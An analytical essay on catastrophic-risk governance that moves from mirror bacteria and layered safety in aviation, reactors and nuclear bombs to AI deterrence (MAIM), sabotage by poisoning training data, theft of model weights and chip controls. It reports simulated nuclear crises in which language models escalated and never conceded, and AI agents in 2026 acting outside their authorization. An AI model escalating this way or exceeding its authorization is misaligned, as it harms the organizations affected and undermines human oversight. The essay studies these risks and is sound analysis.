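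Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. In Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, two of the scientists estimate that it will take 10 to 30 years. They also say that some of those who signed the warning had spent years working towards the technology. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that they would be safe. The J. Craig Venter Institute's press release, *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024), presents the article as the start of a wider conversation with governments and other scientists.

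That conversation continued at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and much of it was about where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and few scientists want to ban them. But better tools for making these molecules also bring a complete mirror cell closer. Stopping the research early would prevent the development of useful drugs, while allowing everything short of a living cell would leave many laboratories one step away from making one.

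Mirror bacteria are close to the best case for voluntary restraint. A mirror bacterium would have few uses that mirror molecules do not, and it would threaten the person who made it as much as anyone else. The scientists who could make one are few enough to know each other, like the microbiologists who suspended recombinant DNA research in 1974. But these advantages will shrink as the tools improve. By publishing their warning, the scientists also told anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe what to work on, a risk they had to accept to persuade their colleagues. If mirror bacteria ever become easy to make, restraint will have to be supplemented by controls on materials and equipment.

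### Designing for human error

Scientists can avoid accidents with mirror bacteria by not making them, but airlines have to fly. Aircraft and reactor designers therefore assume that parts will break and people will make mistakes. They put several barriers between a mistake and a disaster, and try to make the barriers independent so that whatever defeats one does not also defeat the others.

In a typical reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a thick containment building surrounds the vessel. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped. At Chernobyl in 1986, the reactor had no comparable building, and the explosion spread radioactive material across Europe.

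Aviation also learns from mistakes that end safely. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system under NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. By contrast, the superiors of the missile officers at Malmstrom in 1962 never learned what the officers had done, and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his log.

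Regulators have also set numerical targets. Under American and European guidance for airliners, a system failure that would cause a crash should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. This figure applies to each type of system failure separately, not to crashes as a whole, many of which involve pilots, weather or maintenance.

Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion per flight hour from experience. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. New designs were supposed to do no worse. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the one in ten million equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each. The rules also require that no single failure cause a crash, however unlikely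 that failure is.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core will be seriously damaged. A core can melt without harming the public, as at Three Mile Island, so the commission uses a stricter benchmark of one in 100,000 for a large, early release of radiation. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors had a one-in-10,000 risk of core damage per year, a core would be damaged about every 23 years on average.

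A safety target can fail to protect people if the analysis behind it is wrong. Boeing gave its 737 MAX a new automatic system that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Its engineers expected pilots to recognize a failure of this system and react within seconds, so they did not class such a failure as catastrophic, and the strictest requirements did not apply. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft around the world until Boeing had changed the design.

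### When barriers fail together

Common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables several systems at once, have caused disasters with both reactors and airliners. The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, and losing all three seemed almost impossible. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the fragments cut the lines of all three systems, which ran close together in the tail. The crew steered with the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

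The reactors at Fukushima in Japan could draw power from the electricity grid or from emergency diesel generators. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the grid connections, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment they fed, much of it in basements. Three cores melted. One air-cooled generator on higher ground kept working and saved two other reactors at the site.

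Safety statistics depend heavily on whether one counts damaged cores or accidents. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the target risk of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, one would expect two damaged cores. The three best-known accidents damaged five. If each core had failed independently, five or more would be damaged only about one time in 20. But one tsunami caused three of the failures. If one counts Fukushima as a single event, there were three accidents where one would expect two, and three or more would happen about one time in three. The target may roughly reflect how often accidents happen but still badly understate how much damage one accident can do.

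### The bombs at Goldsboro

Nuclear weapons designers faced the same problem. Until the late 1950s, American crews kept a bomb's nuclear material apart from its explosives and combined them only when they might need the bomb. Newer "sealed-pit" bombs came fully assembled, so safety depended on switches and locks. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a bomb had four separate controls. If each control failed independently one time in 100, all four would fail together one time in 100 million.

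On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. According to a report by Sandia, which engineered the bombs' electrical systems, the breakup pulled out the safety pins that the crew would have pulled in wartime (National Security Archive, *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*, 2014). One bomb then went through its normal sequence. Its generator started, its parachute opened, its timer ran, its batteries came on, and it sent a signal to fire when it hit the ground.

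A single switch, still set to "safe", prevented the explosion. The break-up of the aircraft had defeated the other controls at once, because they responded to being dropped, whether by accident or in an attack. On the assumption above, the chance of a detonation in such a crash would be one in 100 instead of one in 100 million. *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) describes a memo titled "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb", in which Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, reached the same conclusion about the switch.

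The switch arguably did its job. But *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a film that Sandia made for its own staff, in which engineers mention some 30 incidents of such switches operating by accident. Nobody can turn that into a probability without knowing how many switches were in use and for how long. The second bomb is more revealing, because the impact turned its switch to "armed". It was never close to exploding, since its parachute did not open, and the impact also broke the electrical contacts that it needed to fire. Still, the switch's failure shows that a crash could defeat the last control as well as the others.

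The military was slow to act on the danger. The Pentagon kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air until another had crashed in Spain in 1966 and a third in Greenland in 1968, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). In the mid-1970s a safety review found that nobody could predict how likely the weapons were to detonate in certain kinds of accident. Because no accidental detonation had occurred, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement would be enough. They made the same mistake as people who infer from the years without nuclear war that the risk must be tiny. Sandia's experts found the decision disturbing and prepared new studies, which identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, and later changes made the stockpile safer, but the same four types remained a concern.

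In 2022 the National Security Archive published a history by William Stevens, a retired Sandia official, that describes a culture quite unlike aviation's. Sandia's engineers developed a device that kept a weapon from arming until it sensed a real flight, and they nicknamed such devices "goofproofers". Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. In the 1980s officials evaded questions about a missile warhead carried on bombers. The defense secretary did not ban the warhead from aircraft on peacetime alert until 1990, after Congress and *The Washington Post* had taken up the matter.

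### Locks, keys and targets today

American weapons now have better barriers, which the Department of Defense describes in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons. A "stronglink" blocks electricity from the firing system until it receives a unique pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. Each firing system has two stronglinks with different patterns, so that a flaw in one should not disable the other. A "weaklink" is a part that the bomb needs in order to explode, designed to break early in a fire or crash, before the stronglinks can fail. Goldsboro's second bomb failed to explode partly because the crash happened to break something essential, whereas modern bombs are designed to break in this way.

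Other measures, such as coded locks (known as permissive action links) and the two-person rule, deal with people. The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon and requires each of the two to know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* gives the example of missile silos, where two keys must turn at nearly the same time and are too far apart for one person to reach both.

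The Department of Defense also sets numerical limits, which resemble those for airliners and reactors but measure different things:

| Target | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner: one in a billion per flight hour | Each system failure that would cause a crash | Pilot error, weather, sabotage |
| Reactor: one in 10,000 per reactor-year | Serious damage to the core | Whether radiation escapes |
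| Nuclear weapon: one in a billion per weapon lifetime | Detonation in normal conditions before anyone arms it | Crashes, fires, launches on order |
| Nuclear weapon: one in a million per accident | Detonation in a crash, fire or similar event before anyone enables it | How often accidents happen, launches on order |

The weapon figures rest on the least data, though they look the most impressive. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so a dangerous design is usually discovered within a few years. The United States would need about three million weapon accidents without a detonation to show from experience alone that the chance of one is below one in a million per accident. Blair cites a list of 32 serious accidents. Jason Weaver, a Sandia engineer, explains that designers justify the figures by the principles behind the safety features, with only limited testing. That is a sensible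 way to design a bomb, but it depends on the designers having thought of everything that could go wrong. Stevens quotes a safety official who wanted the public to accept that such risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

Two people can fail together, just as two hydraulic systems can. If a false order reaches both members of a missile crew in the correct format, each will see the other preparing to obey it. In 2007 the US Air Force flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, and they sat unguarded for hours. Several people should have checked the missiles, and each failure to check made the next more likely.

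### What carries over from airliners

The biggest difference is that normally nobody is trying to make an airliner crash. Its failures are usually accidental, so engineers can estimate the chance of each one and multiply those chances together. This method no longer works against an intelligent opponent, who looks for the weakest barrier and may attack several at once. Aum's members acted deliberately, as did the Soviet officials who hid weapons laboratories inside a vaccine company.

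Aviation's experience shows that attackers are much harder to guard against than mechanical failures. After hijackers flew airliners into buildings in September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors designed to withstand forced entry. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock his captain out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The door worked as designed, so the captain could not get back in to stop him. Many airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times, much like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, though some later dropped the requirement. A barrier against one kind of attacker can help another kind, a problem that rarely arises with protections against metal fatigue.

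A nuclear weapon must also never explode by accident yet always explode when the president orders it, and these demands conflict. An airliner's crew can turn back or stay on the ground when in doubt, but a nuclear force that shut down whenever something seemed wrong would tempt an enemy to trigger a shutdown. Better locks are worth having because they can reduce the danger from accidents, thieves and disobedient officers without weakening deterrence much.

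However, neither the two-person rule nor coded locks constrain the president, whom the Department of Defense describes as the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons. Airliner designers would not accept a control that let one person take an irreversible action within a few minutes on doubtful information. Requiring a second official to agree would add a barrier, but it would help little if both officials believed the same false alarm.

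More time would help with that problem, and storing some warheads away from their missiles and aircraft would provide it, because an order given in error would take hours to carry out. In the early 1950s, crews stored the nuclear material apart from the bomb, and a Sandia historian later wrote that safety was then "visible and almost absolute". Separating warheads today would also make those weapons useless for a quick reply and vulnerable while crews reassembled them. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea could accept these drawbacks for its bombers and land-based missiles more easily than one whose whole arsenal might be destroyed in a first strike.

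## Advanced AI: deterrence, voluntary limits and the spread of models

Locks and separate storage protect people from nuclear weapons that already exist. The best-known plan for applying deterrence to AI would act earlier, while a rival is still building the dangerous system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

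### Threatening to sabotage a rival

The concern is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. A state racing to build it might lose control of the system, which could then harm everyone. If the state kept control, it might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless, for instance by locating their hidden submarines. Either way, its rivals would have reason to stop the project.

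Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year.

A worried rival would start with spying. It could then secretly sabotage the project, by getting insiders to tamper with the training data or by hacking the training process so that the finished system performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers' cooling systems or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes will probably be unnecessary.

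Hendrycks and colleagues consider the threat believable because large AI projects are vulnerable to attack. No data centre above ground can currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, explain in advance which activities would bring which response, and accept inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is keeping the rules. They intend the standoff to last for years rather than decades, while states work out a more reliable system of verification.

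MAIM needs rational restraint from both sides. The leading state must decide that a bid for dominance is not worth the likely sabotage. Its rival must attack only projects that are really dangerous, and do no more damage than necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect such restraint from terrorists or small pariah states, whose behaviour is harder to predict. They would limit what these actors can do, mainly by keeping advanced AI chips away from them, rather than try to influence their intentions.

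### Seeing a dangerous project in time

A state cannot sabotage an AI project it has not found. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China are likely to misread each other's progress. Spies and satellites can help a government count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no such physical trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

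Arnold also counts at least a dozen American laboratories building advanced models, some of them at several sites. Monitoring them all requires espionage, and a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also steal the secrets needed to overtake it. A government that discovers the spy cannot easily tell whether the aim was to monitor progress or to steal secrets.

As with missile warnings, even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. If 5 per cent of a rival's large AI projects were dangerous, and analysts flagged 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, about two-thirds of their warnings would be wrong. A nuclear false alarm is over within an hour, when no missiles have arrived, but a harmless AI project may look suspicious for months. A government would then have more time to check its information, but also more time to convince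 itself that its rival is about to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They expect intelligence agencies to spy on foreign AI projects and prepare attacks on them with or without MAIM, which would add inspections and agreed warnings. They also say that, in most projections, recursive self-improvement by AI would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

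This is a good defence of MAIM against an uncontrolled race, but it relies on inspections that do not exist yet. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as his own view, David Abecassis argues that MAIM's reasoning is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat. A government could avoid this problem by making threats unrelated to AI until the rival let inspectors in, but that would amount to blackmail.

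Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison weakens their case, because the attacks on Iran led to less inspection.

### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, including a clear line that nobody may cross, and find that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) meets none of them reliably. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps. If AI systems did 30 per cent of a company's research one year, 50 per cent the next and 70 per cent the year after, no single increase would look like an act of war.

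The MIRI essay explains why an earlier line would be hard to draw. Training a model to write better software also makes it more useful for AI research, so a ban on dangerous progress would also block much ordinary progress. Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities may grow after training as people give it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

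Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a line, and that sabotage is justified if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts apply vague words like "reasonable" every day. If talks fail to make the limits clear, early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

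Vague limits can deter, but the grid is an easy case because everyone would notice a national blackout and know that it was serious. Sabotage is harder to use as a warning, because a developer who mistakes it for a software bug has not been warned. Yet Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend covert attacks partly because training is so unpredictable that a failure may look like an accident.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer whoever the saboteur is. That is reasonable for the general risk, but a warning is useful only if the victim knows which government sent it and what that government wants to stop.

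Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of those chips. Both are easier to see than a research method, and there would still be time to react after someone crossed the line. A serious drawback is that such a rule would hold back useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

### Escalation

Other states may also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that preference by threatening massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects while fortifying them and hiding their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without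 good communication.

Weak sabotage would also push states towards stronger measures. The MIRI essay points out that developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 per cent of the chips in an AI project, training that would have taken nine months would take about ten. In the war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides but never stopped either. He admits the sample is small.

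In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that if AI helps companies fix the flaws that hackers exploit, missiles may become the only threat left, and a government might fire one at the wrong data centre. They also doubt that MAIM can last, because algorithms and chips will keep improving until nobody needs a giant data centre to surpass today's most advanced systems.

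Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states threaten to sabotage a project before it succeeds. The threat can also be useful without stopping the project, because a state that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research. If that state refuses to talk and keeps fortifying, they argue, others will know its intentions are hostile and can consider "sober next steps".

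A delay can be valuable. But although MAIM does not require retaliation, the target of sabotage can still retaliate, and a government deciding whether to attack has to consider that. The "sober next steps" against a determined, fortified rival could hardly exclude the war that critics fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject MAIM, because they think a race would also raise the danger of nuclear war and cannot say whether MAIM or a race would raise it more.

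### The lure of a decisive win

Superintelligence might give whoever builds it control of the world. A government that believed this would not give up just because sabotage might delay it by a few months. It might also race out of fear that its rival would otherwise dominate it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two states. The table shows one state's payoffs, first as supporters of racing see them and then as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise them. They intend the numbers mainly to rank the outcomes.

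| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, as revised | 3 | 1 |

With the supporters' numbers, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers overstate the rewards of racing. Racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the winner may not dominate anyone, because a rival could steal its model or attack its data centres. If AI improved itself very quickly, humans would also be more likely to lose control of it.

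The revision removes the reward for racing against a rival who holds back, so a state does equally well either way in that case. If the rival races, holding back is still worse. On these numbers, a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

The threat of sabotage can change that. If it reduces the expected payoff from racing by half a unit, a state does better by holding back as long as it thinks its rival is less than 50 per cent likely to race. If it reduces the payoff by only a tenth of a unit, that likelihood has to be below 10 per cent. So MAIM could work without making a racing state's project certain to fail, but the weaker the sabotage, the more states must already trust each other to hold back.

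Leaders may also accept very large risks. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They contrast this with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test. He would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, and a 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as large.

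Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would seek dominance at all costs if it expected a strong response. They may be right, but Kennedy went ahead with the confrontation over Cuba even though he put the chance of war at one in three or higher, and he had far less to gain than a state seeking dominance through AI. MAIM also has to work before anyone achieves dominance. If several groups obtained AI capable of providing it, Herd's argument that the most ruthless holder would strike first would apply.

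### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

AI may also affect restraint if decision-makers use it for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions, but officials could still use language models to assess a crisis and suggest responses.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. In every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one,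 and the opponent could not tell that the change was unintended.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions with an observable response, a category that seems to include alerts and threats as well as use. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of these actions, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the level of tactical use. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

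GPT-5.2 did much better with a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models, mostly because it held back while they escalated. With one, it won six out of eight. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, once because Gemini chose it and twice because a simulated accident made GPT-5.2's already extreme choice worse.

These results do not show how states behave. The rules rewarded escalation, because the player who chose the more violent action each turn gained territory, and a player who gained enough of it won. The game treated nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both players chose all-out war in the same turn. A real leader who launched alone would expect to lose his own cities, and Waltz's theory depends on the fear of that loss. The models had nothing to lose, and in some scenarios they were told that their opportunity might never come again. No human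 leaders played the same games for comparison. Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev.

Models chose nuclear weapons much less often in a different test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but almost never recommended using them in the benchmark.

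The studies measure different things, single answers in one and whole games in the other, but the contrast suggests that the rules and the pressure to win explain much of Payne's result. Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times and found that all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. They have no human answers for comparison either. The inconsistency may be the most useful finding for a government that wants advice in a crisis, because a rational leader can do little with advice that changes from a nuclear threat to restraint when the same report is read again.

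### Restraint by AI companies

Private companies build the most advanced AI systems and decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Anthropic, a leading developer, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A rational argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one overtake it. But only one company can have a significant lead at a time, so if every developer followed the same rule, at most one would pause. None would pause when the race was close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

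Companies did pause some of their work later that year. In August OpenAI announced it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI said it would also pause other training, testing and operation of its most capable models when those models used tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards.

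AI agents had repeatedly acted outside their authorization in 2026, sometimes against other organizations' computers, and these incidents may count as near-misses.

The pauses count against the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that voluntary halts are hardly worth considering. Their argument was mainly about governments, which cannot check that a rival has stopped too and whose armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt. Companies have other reasons for caution, such as their reputation and the risk of lawsuits. Still, these cases were easier than the one that matters most, because the danger had already appeared and the August pauses were short. A two-week pause uses up about an eighth of a four-month lead over the nearest competitor, and all of a two-week lead.

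On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press, each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible committee on its board. The auditors are an advantage over the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that finds its promises too burdensome can change them, as Anthropic did in February. The accord also does not bind foreign developers, so it cannot reassure an American company that fears a Chinese competitor.

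### Chips, copies and open models

Denial works best when a technology depends on something scarce that officials can count. Advanced AI chips fit this description fairly well, because only a few companies can make them and training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests.

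Hendrycks and colleagues would treat AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named each buyer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could estimate their location from signal delays, accurately enough to identify the country, and switch themselves off if someone had smuggled them abroad. They could also need regular permission to keep running, or refuse to connect to chips that were not on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim that these measures would stop all smuggling.

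Better training methods will gradually weaken these controls. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, and that this number falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, it would take about 370 chips, few enough that a smuggler might hide them.

Chip controls do even less to contain a trained model. The model is a file of numbers, known as weights, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training did. A thief can steal the model by copying the file. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' protection against theft is generally thought to be at level two or three on a scale where level five would stop the best-resourced states.

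Stealing model weights also creates a conflict within MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues list it among the covert steps a state could take against a rival, because it narrows the gap between them. But every theft creates another holder of the weights, who may guard them less well than the original owner. A theft that eases tension between two great powers could help the weights reach someone neither power can deter.

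Many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download an open model, and its developer cannot recall it, see how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an ability that only a few companies have in January will be available to everyone around May. The gap may not be the same for every dangerous ability, and a developer could decide not to release a model that had one. But AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly publish open models, so an American ban would not stop the supply.

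Four months is very short compared with the eight decades nuclear weapons have taken to reach ten states. It also makes the argument from numbers much stronger, because nobody can watch or threaten everyone who has downloaded a file.

### Preparing for the spread of dangerous abilities

If denial cannot last, governments can try to make misuse less harmful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the best place to stop an attack is often far from the AI model. A model cannot detect fraud from a request to write a polite business email, but the recipient's email filter and bank may catch it. They also warn that limiting AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those companies' security. If one company's security failed, a society that had relied on denial would have few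 other defences.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a related proposal in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). A new ability usually appears first in a few expensive systems and becomes cheap and common later. She calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. For example, if a leading model can find flaws in common software, defenders can use it to find and repair them before criminals have a similar model. Trying to stop the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls as the cost of the technology fell.

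Hendrycks and colleagues reply that attackers have the advantage in the areas that matter most. A web browser can update itself within days, but the software in a power station or waterworks may go unpatched for years, because the plant cannot stop running or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Medicine is slow too. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorization.

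The reply is convincing for pandemics and old control systems, but less so for ordinary fraud or well-maintained software. The reply also depends on what AI adds to an attacker's abilities. The biology trial found no clear benefit for beginners, but it used models from mid-2025.

Denial and resilience are less opposed than their supporters suggest, because Toner's plan takes time and denial can provide it. If a defence against a new kind of attack takes 12 months to build, a buffer of four months leaves people exposed for eight. Stretching the buffer to ten months through better security and chip controls would reduce that to two. But if nobody builds the defence, these measures only postpone the danger by six months. A government that restricts chips should therefore be able to say how it is using the time it gains.

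### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Advanced AI most resembles nuclear weapons in the early stages of a national programme. Chips, like uranium, are a physical bottleneck, and only a few states can compete for the lead. The temptation to attack a rival before it finishes also arose over China's nuclear programme in the 1960s.

Verification is much harder for software than for physical weapons. Inspectors can watch a factory destroy a chemical shell and can weigh uranium, but they cannot confirm that a developer has deleted the last copy of a model. A warhead's power also stays roughly the same, whereas a model may become more dangerous when someone gives it better tools, so an agreement about which models are safe would need constant revision.

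The decision-makers are also different, because MAIM threatens governments but companies develop the AI. If China warned the United States to stop an intelligence recursion, the American government would first have to find out what its own companies were doing and then make them stop. The MIRI essay adds that a government might let them continue for fear of spoiling its best chance of winning. A voluntary accord would not help much if one company refused.

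Deterrence is also weaker when the attacker is hard to identify. Radars and satellites can show where a missile came from, but a hacker can imitate another country's methods. According to Wildeford and Delaney, advanced AI would make such disguises more convincing, and an attack might even come from an AI system with no clear owner to punish. A third party could then sabotage an American project in the hope that the United States would blame China.

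The most important difference is that MAIM gives states more reason to act early. A nuclear state with second-strike capability can wait out a doubtful warning because it can still retaliate if attacked. A state relying on MAIM may never be able to respond if it waits too long and its rival's project succeeds. MAIM therefore resembles the stable nuclear balance of the later Cold War less closely than it resembles the years when one side was still building its arsenal and the other wondered whether to strike before the opportunity passed.
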